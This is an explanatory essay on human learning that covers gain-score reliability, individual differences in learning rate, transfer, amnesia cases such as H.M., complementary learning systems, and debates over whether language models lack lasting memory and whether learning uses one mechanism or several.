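Woodrow measured improvement by subtracting each person's first score from the last. Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, warned that these gain scores lead to false conclusions. Good luck on the first test makes a person's improvement look smaller than it was, and bad luck makes it look larger. Subtraction also removes much of the real difference between people, while the luck in both scores adds up.

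Suppose people's real starting levels have a variance of 100, and luck adds 16 to the variance of any score. Practice then helps some people more than others, and their real gains have a variance of 16 and are unrelated to their starting levels.

| | Real variance | Variance from luck | Reliability (real share of the total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 100 | 16 | 0.86 |
| Last score | 116 | 16 | 0.88 |
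| Gain | 16 | 32 | 0.33 |

Both tests are good, but two-thirds of the variation in gains is due to luck. If people's real gains on two such tasks correlate at 0.6, the observed correlation will be 0.6 × 0.33, or 0.20. With 56 people, correlations of that size often arise by chance, and Woodrow treated any below 0.26 as probably due to chance.

But he knew about this danger and averaged several days' scores at the start and end of the experiment, which raised the average reliability of his first and last scores to 0.94. Williams and Zimmerman, in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* (1996), add that textbooks get their pessimistic figures by assuming that scores are equally spread out before and after practice, and that gains can be quite reliable if practice widens the spread.

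In Woodrow's adding task, the standard deviation rose from 11.3 for first scores to 21.2 for last scores. Based on his reliabilities for this task, luck contributed about 19 to the variance of the gains. Even if first and last scores had a correlation of 0.9, the total variance of the gains would be about 146, which makes their reliability 0.87. So luck is a poor explanation for at least the adding result.

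The units are a more serious problem. Woodrow himself pointed out that going from 90 to 95 may take a much greater increase in ability than going from 40 to 45. He thought a better scale would considerably change his conclusions about gains.

Woodrow's "first score" also came late, because for most tasks it was the average of the first five days, or about 50 minutes of practice. Anyone who caught on in the first few minutes therefore got a high starting score rather than a large gain. This means Woodrow's gains miss most of the learning Newman asked about, where people pick up a rule from a couple of examples.

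### A shared factor in perceptual learning

Yang and colleagues reported a very different result in 2020. They studied perceptual learning, in which people get better at noticing fine differences, such as a slight shift in a line or a small change in a tone's pitch. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, 49 people trained on seven tasks in 35 daily sessions. The researchers estimated how fast each person improved at each task, rather than subtracting one score from another.

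Some tasks were quicker for everybody to learn, which accounted for 38.6 per cent of the variation in learning rates. Differences between people that held across tasks accounted for another 36.8 per cent. If we set aside the differences between tasks, the shared part is 36.8 out of the remaining 61.4. By the formula *S* / (*S* + *P*), people's learning rates on any two tasks would then correlate at about 0.6.

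This experiment had about as many people as Woodrow's and lasted about as long, so neither sample size nor length can explain why the results differ. One likely reason is that most of the tasks were visual and resembled each other more than adding resembles drawing gates. People who slept well and tried hard for 35 days may also have improved faster at every task, which would produce a shared factor without any shared way of learning.

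### Do students differ in learning speed at all?

Ken Koedinger and colleagues reported in 2023 that students start at very different levels but improve at much the same rate. They analysed 1.3 million answers from nearly 7,000 learners who had used tutoring programs, online courses and educational games in maths, science and languages.

Their statistical model fits a straight line to each student's progress on each skill. The line shows the logarithm of the odds of a right answer (75 per cent right is odds of 3 to 1). On this scale, going from 90 to 95 per cent counts as more progress than going from 50 to 55, because it is harder. The slope is the student's learning rate, typically about 0.09 per practice question. The table compares students at the 25th and 75th percentiles of either starting level or learning rate, with the other held constant.

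| Student | Practice questions needed to get 80 per cent right |
|---|---|
| Low starting level | About 13 |
| High starting level | About 4 |
| Low learning rate | About 8 |
| High learning rate | About 7 |

*Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”* (2024) found similarly small differences in learning rate among more than 15,000 students working on six geometry topics in another tutoring program.

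If everyone learns at nearly the same rate, it makes little sense to ask whether fast learners are fast at everything, though people could still share a single learning mechanism.

Justin Skycak, who has taught accelerated maths classes, thinks the result depends on when measurement begins. Students in these programs usually read a text or hear an explanation before their first practice question. In *Critique of Paper*, he compares two students after that instruction. One starts at 75 per cent correct and needs three or four questions to reach 80, while the other starts at 55 per cent and needs 13. Most people would call the first student the faster learner. But both improve by 0.08 to 0.09 per question, so in the model they have about the same learning rate, and the rest of the difference is counted as prior knowledge.

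Skycak also describes a boy he mentored, who got the top mark in an American calculus exam after about 400 problems. A class of five he taught worked through about 4,000 and averaged 3.6 out of 5. The boy had already spent three years discussing maths with Skycak every weekend, so some of his advantage was probably prior knowledge. But Skycak is right that the model cannot separate prior knowledge from quick understanding of the explanation.

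Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, found that even the learning rates during practice depend on which answers the model includes. Some students had answered a handful of questions on a skill and others several hundred. Many tutoring programs move students on once they have mastered a skill, so fast learners have short records. In some datasets, a few long records contain most of the answers. In one online course, the 16 per cent of records with more than ten answers contained 80 per cent of all answers.

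The researchers ran the model again using only the first ten answers in each record. Their estimate of how much students differ in starting level hardly changed, but in the typical dataset their estimate of how much students differ in learning rate rose by 118 per cent.

Lee and colleagues also analysed short and long records separately where they had enough data. In records of up to ten answers from a middle-school geometry course, a student one standard deviation above the average learning rate improved twice as fast as a student one standard deviation below it. In longer records, the ratio was only about 1.2. This is probably because people learn quickly at first and then level off, so a straight line through a long record hides early differences. Lee and colleagues don't settle on one explanation, and the estimates from short records may also be less certain because they rely on few answers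 per student.

The software may make students learn at more similar speeds. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner* emphasises that the programs kept students active and immediately showed them whether they were right. A new employee often has to notice mistakes without help, and people could differ much more in how well they notice their own mistakes than in how they respond to a correction on a screen.

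### When nobody has a head start

Researchers can avoid head starts by having people learn arbitrary links. Nobody can know these in advance, so those who know more of them after a few rounds have learned faster. Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues used this method with 169 adolescents in 2009. In one task, the participants learned pairs of words. In a harder one, each word was linked to three others, one for each of three keys the participant could press.

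The faster learners also did better on reasoning and other mental tests, partly because they had better working memory and were quicker at simple tasks. But associative learning still predicted the test scores after the researchers allowed for both. It therefore seems to contribute separately to what the tests have in common, although some participants may simply have known better tricks for memorising.

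Reasoning also seems to help with more realistic material. In *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages* (2020), 36 people took an online course in Python programming. The fastest went through the lessons two and a half times as quickly as the slowest. Faster learners also tended to write more accurate programs afterwards, with a correlation of 0.79. Reasoning and working memory together accounted for about a third of the variation in how well people learned, and skill with numbers for only about 2 per cent.

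These studies use "learning rate" for quite different things, and they disagree about where to count what someone learns in the first few minutes.

| Study | What the researchers measured as learning | Where a very quick start counts |
|---|---|---|
| Woodrow, 1938 | Rise from the first days' score to the last days' | Mostly as starting level |
| Yang and colleagues, 2020 | Rate of improvement over 35 days | Partly as starting level |
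| Koedinger and colleagues, 2023 | Improvement per practice question | As starting level, if it comes from the explanation |
| Kaufman and colleagues, 2009 | Links learned in a few rounds | As speed |
| Python course, 2020 | Lessons completed per session | As speed |

Intelligence tests hardly predicted the gains Woodrow measured, which leave out most early learning. Reasoning did predict learning in the word-link and Python studies, which include early learning. So general ability may matter most at the beginning, when people are working out what a task requires, and less in the long practice that follows. However, only the experiments by Woodrow and by Yang and colleagues tested the same people on many different tasks, and both counted much of the early learning as part of people's starting level.

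A study of chemistry students suggests that one subject helps with another mostly by giving students relevant knowledge. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* (2025) analysed more than 612,000 interactions with an online course at two-year colleges. Students with stronger maths started at a higher level on the mathematical topics but improved at almost the same rate as everyone else. These rates, like Koedinger's, come from records of practice in teaching software, so they may also depend on the length of the records.

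### Three explanations of the general factor

The links between learning and reasoning, and between insight problems and working memory, are part of the broader pattern that the general factor captures. The oldest explanation, which Charles Spearman proposed in 1904, is that all the tests draw on a single underlying ability.

Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway argued in 2016 that no such ability is needed to explain why test scores correlate. On their account, each test uses several processes, and scores correlate because tests share some of them. Some processes are specific to words or shapes, while those that control attention and working memory are needed in almost every test. Weak attention can also limit a person's score despite their other strengths, since someone who loses track of a problem will fail it however good they are with shapes.

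Han van der Maas and colleagues suggested in 2006 that the abilities start out unrelated and strengthen one another as a child develops. A child with a good memory picks up more words, for example, and knowing more words makes it easier to remember what people say.

Each of these can produce exactly the same correlations. Suppose that every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. A single ability would do this if it accounted for half the variation in each test. Overlap would do it if each test used a random half of the brain's independent processes. For mutual strengthening, let *m* and *v* be the levels that a child's memory and vocabulary would reach separately, and suppose that *m* and *v* are unrelated and vary equally. Each ability then adds 0.27 times its own level to the other:

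memory = *m* + 0.27 × vocabulary

vocabulary = *v* + 0.27 × memory

Substituting each equation into the other gives:

memory = (*m* + 0.27*v*) / (1 − 0.27²)

vocabulary = (*v* + 0.27*m*) / (1 − 0.27²)

Both abilities now contain some of *m* and some of *v*, so they correlate at 2 × 0.27 / (1 + 0.27²), or about 0.5. If four abilities all help each other, an effect of 0.16 is enough to make every pair correlate at 0.5.

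We therefore cannot tell which explanation is right from test scores taken on a single day. Researchers can learn more by following people over time, as Rogier Kievit and colleagues did in 2017 with 785 people aged 14 to 25. Those who began with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. This is what we would expect if the two abilities strengthen each other, though good schools or encouraging parents might also have helped with both.

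### Does practice make people better learners?

The three explanations also predict different results when someone improves one ability. If abilities strengthen each other as in the equations, raising a child's memory by 10 points should eventually raise vocabulary by 2.7 points. If tests overlap, practising one should help with others that use the same processes. If there is a single ability, practice will help widely only if it improves that ability rather than just performance on the practised task.

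Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet have combined many studies of *far transfer*, meaning benefits for skills loosely related to what people practised. They express these benefits in standard deviations, and a gain of 0.12 would move an average child from the 50th to about the 55th percentile.

| Practice | Benefit | Effect of better study design |
|---|---|---|
| Chess lessons | 0.34 on school subjects and mental tests | Unclear, because almost no study gave the other children an equally engaging new activity |
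| Music lessons | About 0.2 in the weaker studies | About zero with random assignment and an active comparison group |
| Working-memory training in children | 0.46 on similar memory tasks, 0.12 on distant skills | Smaller benefits |

The working-memory result happens to match the equations, since 0.27 × 0.46 is about 0.12. But the match is weak support for mutual strengthening, because the benefit for distant skills shrinks in better studies. In 2019, Sala, Gobet and colleagues pooled earlier meta-analyses of mental training and estimated that this benefit was zero after allowing for placebo effects and the tendency of journals to publish positive results.

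The benefits of practice can disappear even when the new task is very similar. *Transfer in Rule-Based Category Learning Depends on the Training Task* describes people who practise judging whether the upper of two vertical lines is shifted to the left or right. They get much better at it, but when the display is rotated by 90 degrees, they do no better than when they first started.

When practice does carry over to a related task, it may not make people learn that task faster. *Assessing the functions underlying learning using by-trial and by-participant models* tested this with two visual tasks. People began a related task at a higher level, but the evidence that they then improved faster was inconsistent. Harlow's monkeys did learn faster, but only on new pairs of objects that followed the same rule.

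So practising chess or memory games does not seem to make people better at learning in general. Different kinds of learning may still draw on one ability that practice cannot improve.

An experiment with recordings of speeded-up speech suggests that quick learners can have an advantage in several kinds of listening that training on one of them doesn't provide. *Rapid but specific perceptual learning partially explains individual differences* reports that people who quickly got used to the recordings were also better at understanding naturally fast speech and speech against background noise. Their odds of recognising it correctly were 1.52 and 1.36 times those of slower learners, respectively. Yet extra training on the recordings didn't help people understand speech against noise, and it made them slightly worse at understanding naturally fast speech.

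The best evidence that people can improve something broader comes from school, which lasts much longer than a training experiment. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data from more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises intelligence scores by one to five points. But in an earlier study of about 1,100 Scots tested at age 11 and again at around 70, Ritchie and other colleagues found that the benefits of schooling fitted improvements in particular skills better than an improvement in general ability.

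## Amnesia: reasoning without lasting new memories

In healthy people, good reasoning and good memory tend to go together, so test scores alone can't show whether one can exist without the other. Brain damage sometimes impairs one and spares the other. The best-known case is Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until his death in 2008. He worked as a motor winder in the United States until epileptic seizures made it impossible. In September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both of Molaison's temporal lobes, including much of the *hippocampus*, a curved structure deep in each half of the brain.

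The seizures became less severe, but Molaison could no longer recognise the hospital staff or find the bathroom. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes the tests he took in April 1955, when he gave the date as March 1953. His IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation, perhaps because he was less drowsy. He scored 67 on a memory scale where the average is about 100, and he learned none of the harder word pairs, even after hearing them repeatedly.

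Ten months after his family moved to another house on the same street, he still didn't know the new address, though he remembered the old one perfectly. He could use the lawn mower one day and have to ask his mother where it was the next. He did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without getting any better. The loss was permanent, but his IQ was still 112 in his early seventies, according to *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*.

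His working memory had survived. *The Nature of Amnesia* says he could hold information in mind for about 30 seconds, and Scoville and Milner found that patients like him could keep a three-figure number for several minutes if nobody distracted them. They lost it as soon as they turned to something else.

Molaison could therefore work on a problem in front of him. He could probably have tried a grid puzzle, where the examples stay in view, or compared two suppliers' quotes as Maya does at the hospital. But he could not have learned that one of the suppliers closes on Fridays. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes another patient, who was studying for a doctorate when an illness damaged his hippocampus on both sides. His verbal IQ was 116 and his language was normal, but he had to give up the degree because of his memory.

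### Practice without remembering it

Molaison could still learn some things. Milner, a psychologist, had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. According to the textbook chapter *Introduction to Memory*, he made fewer errors over 30 attempts in three days, though each day he thought the task was new. Later studies found that he started worse than healthy volunteers on similar tasks, but improved steadily and kept the skill for as long as a year.

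Psychologists usually conclude that motor skills and memory for facts depend on different systems. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, object that somebody had to tell Molaison what to do each time. They argue that he gained *motor acuity*, meaning more precise movements, but that a real skill also requires knowing which action to choose, as a tennis player must know when to play a drop shot. If they are right, a learner driver with Molaison's amnesia might steer more smoothly every week and still forget what the instructor had said about roundabouts.

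Getting better at solving problems through practice seems to depend more on memory. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff’s Syndrome* describes six patients with amnesia who practised with five discs (at least 31 moves) and improved less than healthy volunteers. Another patient learned the three-disc version (minimum seven moves) as quickly as healthy people. Seven moves may be few enough to hold in mind. When Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) tested Molaison on mazes, he likewise learned only those with very few turns, and extremely slowly.

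### Growing up with a damaged hippocampus

Molaison was 27 when he had the operation, so he had already learned to speak, read and do arithmetic. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people who had suffered hippocampal damage, one at birth, one at age four and one at age nine. None could reliably remember the events of the day. Yet all three had attended mainstream schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge were average or slightly below.

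Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018), in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, report the same pattern in a later group of 18 patients, with an average IQ of 95 and an average memory score of 61. One patient, Jon, often travels to their London laboratory by underground. Once, the station lift was out of order and he had to climb 171 steps. When he arrived, he said he had taken the lift, because he always did. He had learned from earlier trips that he usually took the lift, even though he couldn't remember those trips.

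Jon learns new facts more slowly than healthy people but later remembers almost as many. In one experiment, healthy volunteers needed three repetitions to recall a set of new facts reliably, while Jon still recalled only half after six. Twelve weeks later, he remembered 17 per cent of the facts from the first session and they remembered 20 per cent. The volunteers had presumably relied at first on remembering the session itself, and that memory had faded.

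Pauly‐Takacs and Moulin (2025) describe a more extreme case in *Slowly learned but not forgotten*. CJ, a 15-year-old boy with amnesia after treatment for brain tumours, learned the meanings of 12 abbreviations alongside his younger sister. He needed far more repetition than she did, but five years later he knew nine of them and she knew three. He rarely realised that the researcher had taught him, and thought he had picked up "VAT" at the bank. He may have come across some of the abbreviations elsewhere in those five years, and one pair of siblings is a small sample. But his results and Jon's suggest that a person can have poor sample efficiency, at least for facts, and still retain what they learn very well.

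These patients don't prove that the hippocampus is unnecessary for learning facts. In the three cases from 1997, it was still 43 to 61 per cent of normal size. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* notes, however, that a loss of about 40 per cent may mean that nearly all its nerve cells have died. Age at injury also matters. A woman who had similar damage at 40 kept her old knowledge but had trouble learning new words and the names of newly famous people. Elward and Vargha-Khadem suggest that a young brain can reorganise itself to learn facts differently. Even so, the children lose their belongings, get lost and depend heavily on family and teachers, according to *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia*.

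### A fast store and a slow one

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed the theory of *complementary learning systems* to explain why the brain might need two ways of learning. An invented example shows the problem they had in mind. Suppose Maya wants to know how often a supplier delivers late, and the true rate is 20 per cent. After each delivery she moves her estimate part of the way towards the latest result, counting a late delivery as 100 and an on-time one as 0.

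| How far she moves each time | Deliveries needed to close at least half the initial gap, on average | Typical error in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the way | 14 | 6 points |
| 50% of the way | 1 | 23 points |
| All the way | 1 | 40 points |

If she moves her estimate by a fraction η each time, the gap shrinks on average to (1 − η)ⁿ of its original size after *n* deliveries. The typical error settles at 40 × √(η / (2 − η)), where 40 is the standard deviation of a single outcome. Small steps make her estimate accurate but slow to change. Large steps let it change quickly but keep it swinging, and at η = 1 it simply equals the latest outcome, so no single step size makes it both quick and reliable.

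On this theory, the brain avoids the choice by using two systems. The hippocampus stores a single event immediately and keeps it separate from similar ones. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, changes gradually and learns what many events have in common. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus *replays* stored events, so the cortex can learn from one event many times. Replay also mixes old events with recent ones, so a month of dealing with a new supplier doesn't overwrite what Maya knows about the others.

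Each of Newman's longer cases would use both systems.

| Task | Fast store | Slow learning |
|---|---|---|
| New job | A colleague's warning about Fridays, or where yesterday's order got stuck | What surgeons usually mean by "urgent", or which shortages become serious |
| Driving | A near miss at one particular junction | Judging gaps in traffic, or expecting a child to follow a ball |
| Maths problem | Which approaches failed an hour ago | Recognising a familiar type of problem |

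Neither system does the reasoning, which relies on working memory. Molaison's mirror drawing suggests that fine control of movement has its own system. The theory fits Jon well. With little help from the fast system, he has to learn facts through the slow one, which takes many repetitions but leaves lasting knowledge. The theory fits Valentine, another patient described by Elward and Vargha-Khadem, less well. At 18 she knew recent facts about her own life, a category that includes teachers' names, better than other people her age, and she apparently hadn't needed years to learn them. But pupils hear a teacher's name every day, so she may still have learned these facts by repetition.

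Dienes, Baddeley and Jansari (2012), in *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning*, consider the simpler explanation that amnesia changes the step size of a single system. They asked an amnesic patient, JC, to guess whether a square would appear on the left or the right. The order was random, so they could measure how much each earlier square influenced his next guess. His guesses fitted a larger step size than those of 50 healthy people, as if the latest squares counted for more. A larger step size could explain why an amnesic person loses track of the recent past, but it doesn't easily explain why JC remembered his childhood normally, because a single system with large steps should have overwritten those memories too.

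### Knowledge without new reasoning

Damage to the frontal lobes can make it hard for people to solve new problems even when they keep their knowledge. Duncan, Burgess and Emslie (1995), in *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, studied patients with superior IQs on the Wechsler scale, which includes tests of vocabulary and other knowledge. The patients scored 20 to 60 points below their Wechsler IQs on tests of *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve new problems where earlier learning is of little use.

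The study was very small. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, point out that three patients with frontal damage showed this gap, while five with damage elsewhere did not. In their own study, they tested 227 patients and 165 healthy people on 12 of Raven's matrices, in which the solver picks the missing piece of a pattern.

| Group | Average score out of 12 |
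|---|---|
| Healthy people | 8.7 |
| Damage outside the frontal lobes | 8.1 |
| Left frontal damage | 7.7 |
| Right frontal damage | 6.5 |

Only the patients with frontal damage did significantly worse than healthy people. Researchers disagree about exactly which brain regions are involved. In an earlier study of 80 patients, Woolgar, Parr and colleagues found that damage to part of the parietal lobes, further back, also predicted a loss of fluid intelligence.

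Mole, Ruffle and colleagues went on to test analogies and deduction in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (2025). A typical deduction question is whether Ann must be taller than Bob if both are shorter than Carl. The same right frontal network mattered for analogies, deduction and Raven's matrices. This is some of the best evidence that puzzles and mathematics share a mechanism, though that mechanism may not help people remember new information, such as a colleague's name.

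We can't conclude from Molaison's IQ score of 112 that he could still reason about new problems. The score came from an earlier version of the Wechsler scale, the kind of test on which Duncan's frontal patients did well despite their trouble with new problems. The other tests that Scoville and Milner report are better evidence, because they found no loss of abstract thinking or reasoning.

### What brain damage can prove

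Duncan's patients and Molaison don't quite form a double dissociation. Molaison kept his reasoning but lost the ability to form new memories. Duncan's patients had trouble reasoning but kept their *old* knowledge, which Molaison kept too. A double dissociation would also require someone who fails at new problems but learns new facts normally. Still, it would be hard to explain Molaison's results by saying that memory tests are simply harder, since he scored above average on reasoning tests and almost nothing on parts of the memory tests.

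His case shows that forming lasting new memories requires something that reasoning about a short problem does not. The two may still share a great deal. Both need attention and working memory, since a person who can't follow a story won't remember it. His case also doesn't show that healthy people reason without using the hippocampus, because someone who has lost it may find another way to do the same task.

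It is also hard to tell which part of the damage caused a loss. Molaison's operation removed almost all of the amygdala, a neighbouring structure, and left part of the hippocampus in place. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* discusses his case among those in which damage may have cut connections between intact regions. Scoville and Milner partly addressed this problem by comparing ten patients. Memory suffered whenever the operation had damaged the hippocampus on both sides. A woman whose operation spared the hippocampus, but probably damaged the amygdala, scored 125 on the memory scale.

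Studies of large groups have a different problem because a stroke often destroys two regions supplied by the same blocked artery. A region that plays no part in reasoning can then appear responsible for the impairment. Cipolotti and colleagues used a statistical model to separate these patterns of damage from the effects on reasoning.

### Is a language model amnesic?

A language model can reason well about a problem it will not remember, and AI researchers often compare such models with patients like Molaison. *Nested Learning* (2025) and *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) use the comparison to explain that a model, like the patient, keeps its old knowledge but soon loses anything new.

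The comparison works best for a model with fixed weights and no notes, but even that model can hold far more than Molaison, who forgot his lunch within half an hour. A model with room for a million tokens can take in about 750,000 words. A person who hears and reads 2,000 words per hour, Patel's figure, would need 375 hours, or 25 days of waking life, to take in as many.

Most AI systems in use can also store information between sessions. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) distinguishes a model's weights and its current input from external memory, such as documents and databases that people can edit. Molaison could have kept a notebook, but he would have had to remember that it existed and what to look up. Software can add the relevant notes to a model's input automatically. But notes are an imperfect substitute. GPT-6 Astra did much worse on unfamiliar games when it had only its notes.

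In another respect, a model with fixed weights is more limited than Molaison. He got better at mirror drawing without remembering the practice, and Jon can learn a fact if he hears it often enough. A user can repeat a fact to such a model any number of times without changing its weights. Developers can retrain the model outside the conversation, but patients have no equivalent.

In terms of complementary learning systems, a language model's training is a slow learner and its input is an unusually exact fast store, but there is usually no replay from the input into training. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that extending a model's input does not turn its contents into long-term memory. *Language Models Need Sleep* proposes a stage that would store in the model's weights what it has learned from its input, and *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*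 (2026) calls a similar process "offline replay".

If replay worked well, it would give models much of what Molaison lacked for learning a new job. It would not by itself fix the other weaknesses models showed in Earthborne Rangers, such as exploring too little and missing their own mistakes.

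## Arguments for one learning mechanism and for several

Molaison lost the ability to form lasting new memories but could still reason, so human learning has at least two parts. The disagreement is about the part that turns a little experience into a usable rule or skill. It might be one general method that works on puzzles, cars, jobs and theorems, or several methods.

### Skills too new for evolution

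Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, argued for a general method in November 2025. He told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

Sutskever's argument depends on how old a skill is. Animals have had to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution may have helped people a great deal with both. He thinks he could recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five, though he had spent most of his life at home. But mathematics and programming are far too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. If people also learn those quickly and reliably, he says, the reason is probably not a complicated prior, and people may just have "better machine learning, period".

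The weak point in the argument for one mechanism is the inference that people must learn mathematics by one general method because they have no special gift for it. Reading is also too recent for people to have evolved a special ability for it, and they manage it by reusing part of the brain's system for recognising objects. A mathematician might likewise reuse vision for geometry, language for algebra and a sense of quantity for arithmetic, which would be several old mechanisms rather than one. A comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* raises a similar doubt about the ARC-AGI puzzles, which are supposed to be abstract, though solvers may benefit from their visual knowledge.

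People also designed mathematics and programming for other people to learn. Roman numerals gave way to a notation in which children can do long multiplication. Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater argued in 2008 that languages have adapted to the brain in a similar way, because children pass on only what they can learn. Some of the speed of human learning may therefore come from how well the subject suits people, rather than from the learner's ability. The learning is also not always very fast. An hour of maths on every school day for 12 years comes to about 2,200 hours.

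Sutskever also compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every problem available and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student but with even more practice, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever said that some people have "it", and that he had known one such person at university.

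This "it" could be a general ability to learn or years of experience with relevant mathematics. The story also compares two people, who presumably share whatever learning mechanism all people have. So the story is about differences in ability, and the Air Force records are much better evidence of those.

### Knowing how well it is going

Sutskever suggests that several of Newman's cases could share one component, a *value function*, which in reinforcement learning estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends. A chess player who loses a piece knows immediately that something went wrong. A model that takes a thousand steps and gets a single score at the end can't tell from that score which steps were mistakes. With a good value function, it could learn to avoid an unpromising approach as soon as the approach failed.

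He says teenagers can tell straight away how badly they are driving, so they correct themselves without an outside score. Newman needed a similar sense to drop his search for a quantity that always falls, and Maya needs one when nobody tells her that an order was a mistake.

Sutskever suspects that emotions serve part of this function. He recalls reading about a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage. The man was still articulate and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. If he lost his value function, people can solve at least some puzzles without one, so it can't be the single skill behind all four cases.

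Sutskever doesn't think a value function is the whole answer, because a system without one could learn the same things more slowly. He thinks poor generalisation is the deeper problem and that a single missing principle of machine learning would fix it. He has opinions about what the principle is but wouldn't discuss them publicly. He described the system he has in mind as a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows very little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

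### Byrnes on learning that imitation can't copy

Byrnes also thinks people have a general learning system. By his estimate, about 96 per cent of the human brain by volume starts out with nothing useful stored and learns from experience. The rest, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies drives such as hunger and curiosity. He places human learning in the broad family of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a learner builds a model of the world, uses it to choose actions, and permanently adjusts itself afterwards. The same system learns cooking, chess and algebra, although its parts have different learning rules.

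Byrnes says "real" continual learning has to produce new ways of thinking, each built on earlier ones, and not just keep track of new information. It also has to work when there is nobody to copy. Over thousands of years, people invented language, science and an economy without any outside teacher. He imagines sealing a group of human geniuses in a virtual world for a century, where they would develop entirely new fields of science.

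He argues that a model cannot acquire this ability by imitation. Suppose a program learns the Atari game Breakout from scratch, changing its weights over a million steps. A second network, of the type used in language models, is trained on the whole history to predict every move. Its developers then freeze its weights. The second network may play like a beginner or an expert, depending on the play in its recent input. But to imitate the first program's improvement, it would have to reproduce, through temporary activity alone, what that program did by changing its weights a million times.

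An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, find the one that the Breakout player used and run it. A real network can learn only the closest approximation that a network of its type can compute. Byrnes says that language models can likewise imitate Joe before or after a month of studying an advanced branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the process by which he changes over that month, at least not in a way that would extend to years of work in an entirely new field.

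Byrnes accepts that examples in a model's input can have the effect of a few weight updates. He also says his argument doesn't show that language models are unintelligent or that they could never become superintelligent. The argument doesn't apply if a company keeps retraining its model, because the model then learns through the retraining.

Some evidence counts against even the narrow claim. In 2022 Michael Laskin and colleagues trained networks on the learning histories of game-playing agents. The networks went on improving at new tasks of the same kind while their weights were frozen. Byrnes is reluctant to take this result at face value. The progress of 2026 doesn't settle the matter either. Models have found proofs that nobody had written, but developers also train them by reinforcement learning, which isn't imitation. Models have also improved over ten playthroughs of a card game, but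 Byrnes is talking about learning that accumulates for decades.

Byrnes's argument therefore applies more to some of Newman's examples than to others. Byrnes thinks future models might match what a group of geniuses could do in a minute, and a grid puzzle takes people only a little longer than that, while a career takes decades. If the missing component is the ability to update weights, it matters for learning a profession but hardly at all for solving the puzzle.

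### Is the cortex a general learner?

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* similarly argues that genes supply the brain with a learning method, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, and that experience builds nearly everything else. The essay describes the dispute as one between evolved and learned modules.

Experiments on ferrets give some support to the view that there is one general learning mechanism. In 2000 Mriganka Sur and colleagues reported that they had redirected nerve fibres from the ferrets' eyes into the pathway for hearing soon after birth. The part of the cortex that normally processes sound developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, much as cells in the visual cortex do. The ferrets could also use this area to see, though less sharply than usual. So at least some cortex can learn to handle a kind of input it does not normally receive.

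The main objection to a single mechanism is that regions of the adult brain specialise in much the same way from person to person, which suggests inherited modules. Most people have an area that responds strongly to faces, in about the same place, and damage there can leave someone unable to recognise relatives. But areas can be this consistent without being inherited modules. Literate people have an area that responds to written words, also in about the same place, and nobody inherits a module for reading. A general learner with the same initial wiring in everyone could produce both areas. So when brain damage in an adult impairs one ability and spares another, it shows that the two had come to depend on different tissue, but not that the brain learned them in different ways.

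### Ants, bees and sick rats

The psychologist C. R. Gallistel argues for several mechanisms, mostly from research on animals. *The Replacement of General-Purpose Learning Models with Adaptively Specialized Learning Modules* (Gallistel, 2000) contrasts two traditions. Theories of association come from philosophy and explain nearly all learning by links between experiences. The alternative comes from zoology and starts from the problems each animal has to solve.

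Desert ants show the difference. An ant wanders in search of food, then runs straight home by a route it has never taken. If it went 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, the nest is 50 metres away (√(30² + 40²)), about 37 degrees west of due south. If an experimenter picks up the ant when it finds food and puts it down somewhere else, it still runs about 50 metres in that direction, then searches for the nest in the wrong place. The ant must have been adding up its own movements, because it had no chance to associate landmarks with the way back.

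Honeybees generalise further beyond their experience. Fred Dyer and Jeffrey Dickinson (1994) raised bees that had seen the sun only in the late afternoon, when it is in the west, then let them fly on a cloudy morning. Bees dance to show the direction of food relative to the sun, and these bees danced as if the sun were in the east, where they had never seen it. Bees seem to inherit the general shape of the sun's daily path and learn the local details.

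Rats are selective about what they associate. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water while lights flashed and a clicker sounded. Rats that later felt sick avoided the flavour but not the lights and noise. Rats that received electric shocks did the opposite.

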